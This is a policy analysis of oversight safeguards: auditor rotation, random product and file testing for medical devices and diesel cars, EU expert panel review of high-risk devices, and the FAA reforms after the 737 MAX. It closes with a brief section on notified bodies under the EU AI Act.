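Studies disagree about how auditors behave in the final years before rotation. In the United States, Gipper and colleagues found that outgoing partners worked fewer hours in their last two years than in the three years before. In China, Lennox and colleagues found that audits were better in both the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Cameran and colleagues found that Italian audit firms became more cautious in the last three years of a nine-year term, which could reflect fear of the successor's scrutiny or better knowledge of the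 client.

### When two time limits collide

Rotating both partners and firms can leave one partner with a very short term. Italian audit firms must leave a client after nine years and partners after seven. If the first partner serves the full seven years, the second has only two before the firm must leave. EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon* summarises research on this situation by Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, who found that audit quality was lower when the partner had a short time left.

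The researchers give three possible reasons. A partner with two years left gains little from learning about the client, cannot easily take over a predecessor's unwritten knowledge, and may feel less pressure from a successor who is not yet involved. The study measured audit quality through the companies' financial reporting, so the usual doubts about such measures apply. But the partners' short terms resulted from the law rather than simply from a choice by the client or auditor, so the comparison is more convincing than one based on voluntary changes.

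The two limits determine how long the last partner serves. The table assumes that each partner stays as long as the law allows.

| Rule | Limit for the firm | Limit for partners | Successive partners' terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 years | 7 years | 7, then 2 |
| EU default | 10 years | 7 years | 7, then 3 |
| Netherlands | 10 years | 5 years | 5, then 5 |
| EU with extension by tender | 20 years | 7 years | 7, 7, then 6 |

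A five-year limit for partners fits exactly twice into a ten-year limit for the firm. Germany has had the same combination since its 2021 reform. An audit firm subject to the EU default can also avoid a short last term by replacing its partner after five years instead of seven. This adds little burden, so lawmakers who want both kinds of rotation have good reason to choose limits that fit together.

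### Most companies moved from one large firm to another

The EU also hoped that firm rotation would open the market to smaller audit firms. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit most large companies. In 2011 their combined market share exceeded 85 per cent in the great majority of member states. Each required change of firm would at least give smaller firms another chance to bid.

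Smaller audit firms got more invitations to tender, but the European Commission's study found that the larger and more complex the company, the less likely they were to take part or win. More than half of the companies it examined changed auditor between 2016 and 2020, yet the Big Four kept a high share of the market. The study concluded that the reform had made auditors more independent but had not increased competition as intended.

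In Federsel's sample of 1,542 companies, 72 per cent of the 555 changes of audit firm were from one Big Four firm to another. In 77 cases a company left the Big Four for a smaller firm, and in 37 a company moved the other way. Smaller firms therefore gained a net 40 clients, a real shift but far too small to end the dominance of the Big Four.

*Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* tries to separate the effect of the rule from other changes in the market. It compares the affected companies with EU companies that were not publicly held, with the United States, and with Italy, where the rule was already in force. It estimates that the reduction in concentration was "limited or absent".

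Rotation may even disadvantage smaller firms. Each tender costs money to enter, and a firm that rarely wins can't spread that cost over many audits. Grant Thornton announced in 2018 that it would stop bidding for the audits of large British companies because competing with the Big Four was too difficult, and several smaller firms left the Dutch market for public-interest entities. Market concentration also limits rotation, because a large company that must leave one of the Big Four has at most three others to choose from, and fewer if one of them already provides services that would compromise its independence as auditor.

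### When the state chooses the auditor

Under ordinary rotation, the company still picks its next auditor. An audit firm with a reputation for being difficult may win fewer tenders, so rotation can make it less afraid of losing its present client but more anxious to please future ones. South Korea has tried to address this by taking the choice away from companies part of the time.

South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010 and then went back to rotating only partners. After a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, parliament passed a stricter law in 2017. A listed company may now choose its auditor for six years, and the financial regulator then designates one for the next three. The first auditors appointed under this cycle checked the accounts for 2020.

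A designated auditor doesn't need the managers' approval to get the work, and the managers can't dismiss it for being strict. But the company still pays the auditor directly, whereas auditors in the Gujarat experiment received a flat fee from a central pool. Designation also means more first-year audits. A company that replaces its designated auditor after the three-year term has two new audit firms every nine years, compared with one every ten years under the EU's basic limit.

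Korean regulators previously designated auditors for companies they considered risky. Kim and Yi (2009), which Horton and colleagues list among the favourable results, found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with designated auditors. But a company that the regulator is watching has reason to be careful whoever audits it. The newer system avoids this problem because it periodically designates auditors for ordinary companies too.

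The effect of designation is hard to judge by comparing the years before and after the reform, because the same law introduced standard audit hours, which could improve audits without any change in who chooses the auditor. But companies entered the designation cycle at different times, so researchers can compare those that already had a designated auditor with similar companies still waiting for one, since the other new rules applied to both.

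### What is established about rotation

Changing audit firms alters what auditors treat as important, at least in the first year, but the effect on audit quality remains uncertain. The EU's rule has not done much to increase competition. Partner rotation costs less, and the Italian results support it, but the American results do not.

No study has shown that either kind of rotation prevents large frauds, and studies of the usual size are very unlikely to. Suppose that one listed company in 1,000 commits a fraud like Parmalat's each year. Federsel's sample of 6,103 annual reports would then contain about six such frauds, and the 555 reports by new audit firms would probably contain one or none. Even if new firms caught twice as many frauds as old ones, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers therefore study accruals and key audit matters, which every company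 has, but their results provide little evidence about the rare cases that led lawmakers to require rotation.

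## Random testing of products and files

A new audit firm still works mainly from its client's records, which may describe a different product from the one the factory makes. A laboratory that tests the product itself avoids this problem, as long as the maker can't choose which items the laboratory gets and the test can detect the fault. EU rules on medical devices and cars both provide for such tests, but the device rules leave much more of the work to the maker.

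### Three things called sampling

Certifiers and authorities use "sampling" to mean testing devices at a factory, reading some of a manufacturer's technical files, or taking products from the market. The table shows who does each of these for medical devices.

| What they sample | Who draws the sample | From what | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices at the factory | The notified body, during an unannounced audit | The production line or the warehouse | The notified body, an outside laboratory, or the maker under observation |
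| Technical files | The notified body | The files for medium-risk devices | The notified body's reviewers, who read the file and normally test nothing |
| Devices on the market | The notified body or a public authority | Devices on sale or already in use | The notified body, the authority or a laboratory working for them |

File reviews and device tests catch different faults. A chemical test would have revealed PIP's fraud, but a review of its file would not. Testing can show that a device matches its file, but not that the clinical evidence in the file is good enough.

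### Devices from the production line

Under the European Commission's 2013 Recommendation, every unannounced audit should check one device, but a certifier that has examined the product's design, as TÜV Rheinland had for PIP's silicone implants, should test devices of at least three types. It should take them from the end of the production line or the warehouse. If the maker has more than 99 types, the sample should include at least every hundredth type. A variant counts as a separate type if a technical difference could affect its safety or performance, but a difference in size normally doesn't count.

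These numbers are small. The one-in-a-hundred rule doesn't raise the minimum of three until a maker has 400 types. If a maker has 100 types and the certifier visits every three years, testing each type once would take about a century. With a visit every five years, the current legal minimum, it would take about 167 years.

A certifier is therefore unlikely to find a fault confined to a single product, but it has a good chance of catching a factory-wide fraud. If half the types in a large range contain the wrong material, three types drawn at random will include at least one of them about seven times in eight. The certifier also picks the devices itself, which is a clear improvement on 2001, when the French agency wrote to PIP asking it to send five implants.

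The test depends much more on the maker. When the auditors test the device they picked during the visit, they should follow the procedure in the maker's own technical documentation, which the certifier has to validate. The maker or one of its main suppliers may carry out the test while the auditors watch. Qualified staff may test the larger sample on the maker's premises, also under observation.

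One practical reason for this is that medical devices range from contact lenses to X-ray machines, so no certifier is likely to own the equipment to test them all. A maker could also dispute a result from an unfamiliar method.

However, makers design their tests to show that a correctly made product works, so these tests may not detect a substitute material. An auditor who watches a test can make sure that nobody swaps the device, but not that the test measures the right thing.

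The certifier can correct this when it validates the procedure. Where a cheaper material would be dangerous, it can require a test that identifies the material. It can also take two devices from the same batch, let the maker test one, and sometimes send the other to an outside laboratory. This gives the maker a reason to report honestly, much as back-checks did for environmental auditors in Gujarat.

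The certifier also has to avoid revealing its choice before the visit. Under the Recommendation, it should define its sampling criteria in advance and ask the maker for earlier test protocols and results. It should ask for these papers on arrival, because if it requests those for three types a week earlier, the maker knows which three to prepare.

### Devices from the market

The 2017 Regulation also lets certifiers take devices from the market, instead of or in addition to those at the factory. Under the European Commission's earlier Recommendation, certifiers were to do this mainly when they could not take samples at the factory. National authorities could help them obtain devices, and certifiers could test equipment already installed at a customer's premises.

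Certifiers should rely more on samples bought on the market. A maker can't correct or replace a device for the test once the device has been sold. If the maker doesn't know which devices a certifier will buy, it can protect itself only by making all of them properly. However, a fault may have arisen in storage or transport, and the certifier has to rule out a counterfeit before blaming the maker.

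Implants that surgeons remove are another source of samples. Surgeons had probably removed many of the PIP implants they reported to the French agency, and PIP had not selected any of them. A laboratory would have had to allow for some change in the gel after years in a patient's body, but it might still have recognised that the gel did not come from NuSil.

The reform proposed in December 2025 would make market samples more important. Certifiers test devices at the factory during unannounced audits, so if those audits take place only on suspicion, routine factory tests will end too. According to *Proposed EU medtech laws seek more predictable and efficient notified body oversight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission could set rules that vary by device type and risk class for unannounced audits and sample tests. If those rules also required a few market samples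 a year, manufacturers would face a regular check that did not interrupt their work.

### Files for medium-risk devices

Medical devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For many devices in classes IIa and IIb, certifiers read only a sample of the technical files.

Before issuing a certificate, a notified body must currently read at least one file for each category of class IIa devices. For class IIb, it must read at least one for each generic device group, a narrower grouping. It then reads more files during yearly surveillance to cover the whole range within the life of the certificate. The European Commission estimates that 620,000 class IIa devices are on the EU market, or about 83 for each certificate, so one file may have to represent many products.

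The notified body picks files that it considers representative, taking account of the device's risk and novelty, and has to justify its choice. This works well if it picks the products with the weakest evidence. But because the sample isn't random, the results can't show what share of all files is deficient. A manufacturer may also take more care over a file if it can guess that the notified body will read it.

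Under the proposal, the notified body would still read one file per group or category before certification, but it would no longer assess the design of class IIa devices. Devices based on well-established technologies would get a lighter check. Osborne Clarke explains that one file could represent a whole category, instead of a narrower group, for non-implantable class IIb devices of this kind. The Commission could specify how to choose the representative device, for example by picking the one with the highest-risk use.

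The biggest change would come after certification, when notified bodies would stop sampling files every year and would review a file only for cause, such as incident reports, a significant change to the product or doubts about the quality system. They could still ask for a file at any time if they needed it to verify compliance.

The yearly reviews cost about €1.4 billion in fees, around eleven times the European Commission's estimate for unannounced audits. The expected saving of €1.1 billion assumes that for-cause reviews would amount to 20 per cent of the present volume. The saving would be about €1.3 billion at 10 per cent and €1.0 billion at 30 per cent.

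The Commission has a good case for ending repeated reviews of files that have not changed. But its estimate covers only the fees. To judge whether the reviews are worth the money, it would also need to know how many deficient files the reviewers find. For-cause reviews are also a poor way to find devices with too little clinical data, because these look like any other device until patients are harmed.

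Reviewing a small random sample of files would keep part of the check at a much lower cost. Certifiers could review a tenth as many files as they do now, chosen at random, in addition to the for-cause reviews that the Commission expects. The yearly cost would fall from €1.4 billion to about €420 million. Manufacturers would have to keep every file in order, because any file could be chosen.

### How diesel cars passed their tests

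New car models also need approval before sale. A national authority grants it after a testing laboratory, known as a technical service, has tested examples of the model. Some diesel cars had software that recognised the official test. According to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, the software reduced emissions during the test to deceive the testers, then saved fuel in regular driving by letting emissions rise far above the legal limits.

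In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted many times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the following year that it had installed software that lowered emissions during official tests. Such a small sample was enough because all cars of the same model behaved the same way.

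Repeating the official test would not expose such software, so testers need to change the test. A car deserves a closer look if its emissions are low in the official cycle but high when the test starts with a warm engine. According to *Safeguarding compliance with new vehicle emissions legislation* (2018), a notice from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, national authorities received new test methods in January 2017. The Commission also published guidance on suspicious behaviour that could come from a "defeat device", the legal term for such a mechanism.

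The EU then rewrote its approval rules in Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020 (European Union, 2024, consolidated version). Each country must now test vehicles on the market, using an authority that works independently of the one that approves new models. The testing authority can enter a company's premises to take samples and demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms.

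Each country must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with two million registrations must run at least 50 tests. At least 20 per cent of the minimum, ten tests in this case, must cover emissions in a way comparable to the approval tests. Countries that run no more than five tests are exempt from this emissions requirement. With roughly 12 million new vehicles a year, the EU as a whole needs about 300 tests, about 60 of them on emissions.

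Testing a small random sample would be hopeless for finding a few badly built cars among 12 million. It is more reasonable for finding a design fault, because one car can represent its whole model. Suppose 5 per cent of models are designed to cheat and the test detects the cheating. Ten tests on randomly chosen models then have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one that cheats, and 60 tests have a 95 per cent chance. Countries can reach 95 per cent together only if they avoid testing the same models. They have to send their yearly plans to a common forum, which gives them a chance to coordinate.

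The European Commission can also test vehicles at its own expense. It can choose production vehicles, which the maker must supply in return for fair compensation, or registered cars if their owners agree. A registered car is the better sample for detecting fraud because the maker has had no chance to prepare it, although a bad result may be due to poor maintenance. If the Commission hires a laboratory, it can't use the one that ran the original approval test. Medical device rules are much more lenient, since the maker itself may run the test.

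Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* (2020) adds that carmakers that break the rules face large fines. Because the Commission can now test and punish, it can act even when a national authority is reluctant to take action against an important local employer.

### What the vehicle tests found

The European Commission's own tests in 2023 found few violations. According to the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024), no vehicle failed the standard laboratory and road tests. None failed the official test for fuel vapour either, though pilot tests suggested some risk of violations. One vehicle failed the durability test, which checks whether emissions stay within the limits as a car ages.

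Yet some cars that complied with the rules polluted heavily in certain conditions. Petrol cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy load, when the engine burns a richer fuel mixture, supposedly to protect its parts. One diesel vehicle emitted relatively high levels of nitrogen oxides at high altitude because its software had switched off exhaust gas recirculation. The Joint Research Centre attributed all the high emissions to strategies that national authorities had checked and, in principle, approved.

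These results are encouraging about open violations of the rules, but less so about air quality. More tests would not improve air quality, because the pollution came from exceptions that the authorities had accepted. To reduce it, the authorities would have to approve fewer exceptions or attach stricter conditions to them.

The results also come from small programmes. Britain's vehicle agency, DVSA (2025), tested 33 vehicles of seven kinds, from petrol cars to buses and heavy lorries, in its 2023 emissions programme. Even if the 33 had been a random sample and all had passed, the true failure rate could still be up to 9 per cent by the surgeons' rule of thumb. The programme averaged fewer than five tests for each kind of vehicle, so a clean result for any one kind would mean very little.

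Manufacturers do some of the checks on cars in use themselves. The *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (2025) from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, covers the information they gathered and the tests they ran in the previous year. Manufacturers can test more cars than an authority could afford to, but their results are most useful if the authority repeats some of the tests on cars it chooses.

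### Why failure rates from targeted campaigns mislead

National authorities in the EU also test consumer goods together, through a scheme called Coordinated Activities on the Safety of Products. They choose the product groups jointly, collect samples in their own countries and send them to a common laboratory. This saves money, and when one country finds a dangerous product, the others can take it off their markets too.

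Inspectors in such campaigns tend to choose product groups with a history of accidents, and within a group they may pick the cheapest or most suspicious items. As with for-cause visits, the share that fails therefore can't be used to estimate the share of dangerous products on the market. A hypothetical market of 10,000 products shows how large the difference can be.

| Group | Products on the market | Tested | Failed | Failure rate |
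|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious products | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All other products | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Suppose inspectors test 100 suspicious products and 100 others, and 40 of the suspicious products and 2 of the others fail. Testing only the suspicious products would give a failure rate of 40 per cent. Pooling all 200 tests gives 21 per cent, which is still too high if suspicious products make up only a tenth of the market. Weighting each group by its share of the market gives 5.8 per cent. Inspectors can make this correction only if they know how large each group is and have drawn products at random within both.

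Comparisons over time have the same problem. If inspectors get better at spotting suspicious products, the failure rate rises even when the market has not changed. A small random sample each year would show the trend, and inspectors could spend the rest of their budget on products they suspect.

Under EU vehicle law, authorities should test "statistically relevant samples", but they also have to take account of risk and complaints. *Risk assessment for the 2025 In-Service Verification (ISV) of CO2 emissions* (Pavlovic, Broekaert and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 checks on heavy vehicles' carbon dioxide emissions. If authorities use such an assessment to select vehicles, they should not present the resulting failure rate as the rate for all lorries.

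An average failure rate across different products is no better. DVSA's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit programme results 2024* (2025) covers ten product groups, including tyres, motorcycle helmets, brake linings and e-scooters. A single rate for all ten would depend mainly on how many products from each group the agency happened to test.

### How to spend twenty tests

The best use of a small testing budget depends on how much the units vary. If a certifier can afford 20 tests on a breast implant and suspects that the recipe may change between batches, it should take one implant from each of 20 batches, preferably from hospitals, and identify the gel in each. If one batch in ten contains the wrong gel, the certifier has an 88 per cent chance of finding it. Testing 20 implants from a single batch would give it only about a 10 per cent chance, because implants from the same batch would probably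 all be good or all be bad.

Diesel cars of the same model hardly vary, but the conditions they are driven in do, so the certifier would learn more from testing one or two cars hot, cold, uphill and on the motorway than from testing 20 in the official cycle. It should also keep some of the conditions secret until the day of the test, so that engineers can't write software to recognise them.

Tests on new products can miss harm that takes years to appear, however the samples are chosen. An artificial hip that wears out early may pass every test when it leaves the factory, because a laboratory can only partly imitate years of walking. Evidence about long-term wear then has to come from patients, and someone has to judge whether the manufacturer has collected enough of it.

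## Expert scrutiny of high-risk devices before certification

Before surgeons can implant a new hip joint, a notified body must decide whether the maker has enough clinical evidence. For some of the riskiest devices, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to consult independent experts before it certifies them. The notified body must consider the experts' advice, but it can still issue the certificate if they object.

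This clinical evaluation consultation procedure covers class III implants, such as pacemakers, joint replacements and breast implants, and class IIb powered devices that give or remove medicines, such as infusion pumps. The experts sit on panels for different fields of medicine, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run the panels' secretariat since 2022.

### From the file to the opinion

The manufacturer first collects its clinical data in a report. The notified body checks the data and writes an assessment of whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the evidence fits the intended use, and whether the manufacturer has a good plan for collecting more data after sale. It sends this assessment to the experts with the manufacturer's clinical documents. In *Key Takeaways From The EU MDR Expert Panels' First Published Scientific Opinions*, Kebede and Fink (2023) describe the aim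 of the expert review as ensuring that notified bodies correctly assess the quantity and quality of the data.

A group of screening experts has 21 days to decide whether the file needs an opinion. It applies three criteria:

- The device or the procedure for using it is new and could have a major effect on patients.
- Scientific concerns about a component, a material or the effects of a failure have made the balance of benefit and risk significantly worse for this type of device.
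- Serious incidents with this type of device have become significantly more frequent.

The last two criteria concern the type of device, because the device under review is usually not yet on sale. Experts could therefore give an opinion on a new metal hip because older ones had failed.

If the screeners see no need for an opinion, the notified body proceeds with certification. Otherwise, a specialist panel writes one within 60 days of receiving the file, which leaves 39 days after the screening, according to EMA's *High-risk medical devices*. If the panel misses the deadline, the notified body may proceed without an opinion.

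When a panel finds the evidence too weak, the notified body should, if necessary, advise the maker to limit the device to certain patients, run further studies after the device goes on sale, change the instructions or accept a shorter certificate. If the notified body doesn't follow the panel's advice, it must justify this in full, and the Commission must publish the justification with the panel's opinion. National authorities also receive both documents when the notified body grants the certificate, and can investigate if they have reasonable concerns.

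A notified body need not consult the expert panels when it renews a certificate, when a maker has modified its own marketed device without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, or when the device meets EU "common specifications" for the clinical evaluation of its type. The notified body itself judges whether an exemption applies. It has to tell the authorities and send them its assessment, so they could spot a doubtful exemption, but no expert panel checks the decision.

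### The riskiest diagnostic tests

A similar procedure covers class D diagnostic tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV, because a wrong result can endanger both the patient and the public. The panel reads the maker's report on the test's performance and gives a non-binding view within 60 days. There is no screening stage, but tests are exempt if common specifications exist or if a notified body has already certified that type of test under the current rules.

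In this procedure, the expert panel reads the manufacturer's report before the notified body reviews it, so the notified body's conclusions can't influence the experts. But the notified body may then rely on the panel instead of forming its own judgement. The European Commission thinks the procedure confuses the panel's role with the notified body's and wants to abolish it.

### How many devices the experts examine

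The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from EMA's *Medical devices* page of key figures for 2025, and those for 2021 come from the 2024 edition.

| Year | Device files screened | Opinions | Opinions as a share of files | Views on diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 3 | 33% | 15 |
| 2022 | 29 | 7 | 24% | 1 |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 | 8% | 4 |
| 2025 | 118 | 14 | 12% | 0 |

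For 2025, EMA also reports that its experts screened 115 files and found that 11 needed an opinion. These figures are probably lower than the table's because they cover files screened in 2025, while the table covers procedures that ended in 2025. EMA (2026) lists three opinions from the first two weeks of January 2025, and the European Commission lists a fourth. Since a panel has 39 days to write an opinion, the experts had probably screened those four files in 2024. An earlier version of EMA's list includes an opinion of 12 January 2026, probably on a file screened in 2025. Adding the four files and subtracting the one turns 115 into 118 and 11 into 14, which are the table's figures.

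About one file in ten got an opinion in 2025. Over the five years, the panels gave 31 opinions on 277 files. Screening exists to save the specialists' time, so a low share is not in itself a failure. But the share has varied between 2 and 33 per cent, and it is hard to tell whether the devices changed or the screeners became stricter.

EMA could send the panels a random sample of the files that the screeners let through, to check whether the screeners miss weak ones. Sampling one in twenty would have added about five opinions in 2025. If the panels found serious gaps in several of the sampled files, the criteria would be too narrow.

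Novelty is by far the most common reason for an opinion. On 21 August 2026, EMA listed 16 opinions that it had not yet published because the notified body was still assessing the device. The screeners had asked for 15 of them because the device was new, one because of a health concern, and none because of rising incidents. The procedure therefore mainly checks new technology, and does much less to respond to problems with older devices of the same type.

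### What the published opinions changed

The first opinion, from 2021, concerned an implant that touches bone and that the body gradually absorbs. According to the blog post *MDR*, the experts found the literature survey flawed because the new device was similar but not equivalent to products already on the market, so their results could not simply replace its own. The experts also wanted the maker to extend its plan for following patients after the device went on sale.

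The tenth published opinion recommended more clinical data and a review of the device's risks. Citeline's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published* reports that most earlier opinions did the same. The experts evidently wanted more evidence than the notified bodies had been ready to accept, at least for the files the screeners picked.

Outsiders can't tell whether a maker responded to an expert opinion by running a new study, limiting the device to fewer patients or changing nothing, because the public record is incomplete. Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies, states that nobody publishes the notified bodies' justifications alongside the opinions, although the Regulation requires this. The Commission must also publish a yearly overview of the cases where a notified body departed from the advice, but its page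 of opinions links to only two overviews, and the later one ends in June 2023.

The waiting times suggest that an opinion may have some effect. Eleven of the 14 opinions from 2025 were still on EMA's August 2026 list, and the oldest entry dated from November 2024. The notified bodies had been slow to certify these devices, perhaps in some cases because makers were collecting the data that the experts wanted, but notified bodies are often slow for other reasons. A comparison with similar devices that the screeners let through would show how much of the delay came from the opinion.

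These delays also distort the published record. EMA publishes an opinion only after the notified body has finished its assessment, so the cases that are easiest to settle appear first. If a device needs a three-year study to satisfy the experts, the opinion on it stays unpublished for at least three years, even though it may be the best example of useful scrutiny.

### Disagreements over long-term data

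EMA brought panel members and notified bodies together in December 2025 to discuss the procedure. EMA's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) uses orthopaedic implants to show why the two groups disagree. Manufacturers often had too little long-term follow-up or had not properly measured how long the implant lasts. A notified body might accept a file with these gaps while the panel did not.

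The panels prefer data from patient registries, especially the revision rate, the share of patients who need another operation to repair or replace the implant. However, a new implant has no such record. Early measurements, such as X-rays that show whether the implant has moved, can help if there is good reason to think that they predict later failure. Participants also discussed certifying a device in stages, so that the maker could sell it while collecting the missing data. The first patients then bear more of the risk, so a notified body has to be willing to withdraw the certificate if the data are late or disappointing.

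Notified bodies said that when they are uncertain, they often ask makers for stronger evidence to reduce the risk that the panel will disagree with them. This may be the procedure's most important effect. A notified body cannot be sure which files the screeners will pick, so its caution can also improve files that never get an opinion. But some of the extra studies, which cost money and delay useful devices, may protect the notified body's reputation more than they protect patients.

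The panels never learn what happened to their advice. EMA's *Highlights from the 2nd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) summarises an earlier meeting, where participants pointed out that an opinion describes the notified body's assessment before it has acted on the experts' recommendations. A published opinion may therefore include criticism of a weakness that the maker has since corrected. EMA now routinely arranges a meeting between the experts and the notified body during the procedure, but the 60-day limit leaves no time for another round of questions after the opinion. If the experts express only a broad concern, the notified body has to guess what would satisfy them.

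Experts need feedback to learn which of their warnings were useful. To judge the next file better, they would need to know whether the notified body overruled them and how the implant later performed.

### Advice or veto

The panels have no veto because EU law leaves the decision, and the responsibility for it, with the notified body. But the same Regulation already gives other authorities a veto over notified bodies in some cases. If a device contains a medicinal substance, as a drug-coated stent does, the notified body must consult a medicines authority and cannot issue the certificate if the authority's opinion is unfavourable. The same rule applies to devices that use certain human tissues or cells, though a different authority gives the opinion.

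The main argument for giving the panels a veto is that the maker pays the notified body and can take its business elsewhere. A notified body that has approved a file also has to admit a mistake if it accepts the panel's criticism. The experts don't depend on the maker for business and have no earlier approval to defend. And if the evidence for a permanent implant is too weak, a published explanation will not help the patients who already have the device.

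One argument against giving the experts a veto is that they see the file for only a few weeks, while the notified body may have worked on it for months and can demand more tests. The authorities that do have a veto get up to 210 days for medicinal substances and 120 for human tissues. The expert panel also judges the first version of the file, so a veto at that point would block many devices that the maker could fix with a narrower intended use or another study. Makers would also want a right to appeal against a veto, and somebody would have to answer for wrong refusals.

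How often notified bodies are right to overrule the experts matters more than either argument. Suppose the panels object to 24 devices, of which 16 are unsafe and 8 are safe. A veto keeps all 24 off the market. If notified bodies can overrule the panels and use their knowledge of the file well, they might let through six of the safe devices and two of the unsafe ones. If they are mainly trying to please clients, they might let through half of each group, or four safe devices and eight unsafe ones. Advice could be better than a veto in the first case but is clearly worse in the second. Comparing the missing justifications with how the devices later performed would show which case is closer to the truth.

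Until that evidence exists, a second reading by the panel would be a better reform than a veto. The notified body would have to send the panel its reply and the revised file, then wait a fixed time for an answer before issuing the certificate. If the panel still had serious objections, a national authority would decide. With 14 opinions a year, the extra work would be small. The experts would learn what became of their advice, and a public body would be accountable for any refusal.

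### What Congress changed after the 737 MAX

The United States faced a similar question about aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new designs but lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly.

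Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now review and validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it can delegate the finding that a critical design feature complies with the rules. It must also approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf.

The American rule is stronger than the EU consultation because the manufacturer's staff can't overrule the FAA. It is also selective, since the FAA can still delegate routine findings. An EU equivalent would let notified bodies assess most of the file but require a public authority to accept the main clinical assumption, for example that two years of data are enough to predict how an implant will perform after ten years.

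This was easier in the United States because the FAA was taking back a power that already belonged to it. EU notified bodies issue certificates in their own name, so lawmakers would have to decide who is liable when a notified body and an authority share a decision.

A public veto also depends on what the authority knows. Boeing made the 737 MAX software more powerful late in development, and some of the FAA officials involved in certification did not know. Even if they had made every decision themselves, they could still have approved the aircraft based on an outdated description. A maker should therefore have to tell the reviewers about any later change to the features they examined.

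### What the 2025 proposal would change for the panels

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would limit the consultation to class III implants, though the Commission could add other types of device later. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the reform. Dropping the class IIb devices would barely reduce the panels' current work, since only one of the 16 opinions on EMA's August 2026 list concerned such a device.

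The wider exemptions matter more. A modified device is currently exempt only if the manufacturer modified one of its own devices. The proposal drops the words "by the same manufacturer", so a company could apparently start from a competitor's device. The proposal would also exempt a device that followed a harmonised standard (a technical standard recognised by the EU) covering the clinical evaluation of its type. Team-NB objects that such standards usually describe standard devices and may not cover a manufacturer's particular claims for its own product.

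These exemptions would save little time. The screeners already let about nine in ten files through within three weeks, so exempting a device would usually save three weeks and some paperwork. But the notified body alone would then decide whether a device was close enough to an existing one, and the experts disagreed with the notified body on that question in their first opinion.

Where consultation still applied, the notified body would have to give the opinion "utmost consideration" instead of "due consideration", which sounds stricter but would not give the panel a veto. A more practical change would require a notified body that departed from the advice to send its reasons and final assessment to the panel, as well as to its national authority and the Commission. The experts would then learn when a notified body had rejected their advice, but not what happened when their advice was accepted.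 Team-NB wants the justification published on the same platform as the opinion, partly because a critical opinion on its own can damage a notified body's reputation.

Makers of diagnostic tests in the two highest risk classes could ask the panels for early advice on how to collect their evidence. Makers of high-risk medical devices can already do this, and EMA completed 17 such procedures in 2024 and nine in 2025. Early advice can prevent a bad study, but by the time the panels give an opinion at the end, they can only ask for another study. Early advice is voluntary, though, so a maker with weak evidence can avoid it, and it does not replace a check on the finished file.

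The panels would also have the new tasks of helping to settle disputes about a device's risk class and deciding whether a device counts as a breakthrough or as an "orphan" device for a condition that affects at most 12,000 people a year in the EU. Notified bodies could certify breakthrough and orphan devices on limited clinical data if the benefits justified it, and attach conditions such as further studies. The Commission and the group that coordinates national authorities can already ask the panels for advice about any device if they have reasonable concerns. The proposal adds an explicit power to ask expert laboratories to test such a device, which would help where the file looks sound but the product does not match it. Team-NB points out that these laboratories do not exist yet and that the proposal sets no deadline for their advice.

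More tasks require more experts, and Team-NB suggests recruiting some from the notified bodies. Notified body staff know the rules and have assessed many devices, and they would have to stay out of cases involving their own employer. But current rules bar people with interests in a notified body from advising the panels, for good reason. An employee of one notified body might hesitate to criticise a rival whose staff could review the employer's next file. Notified body staff could safely help decide a device's risk class but should not review other notified bodies' clinical assessments.

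## Applying the safeguards to AI notified bodies

Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies will do much the same work that TÜV Rheinland did at PIP, but only for some high-risk AI systems. The Act's procedure makes none of the four safeguards compulsory. Medical device law requires unannounced audits for medical AI, but lawmakers may soon remove that requirement.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

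In the Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The table takes the assessment routes from the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* and the dates from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition or emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
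| Systems in seven other sensitive areas, including recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The product's notified body, or the maker where the product's own rules allow it | 2 August 2028 |

The recognised standards are late, so all biometric systems may need a notified body at first. Once the standards exist, many providers will probably choose to assess their own systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

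The Commission can extend the notified body procedure to the other seven areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

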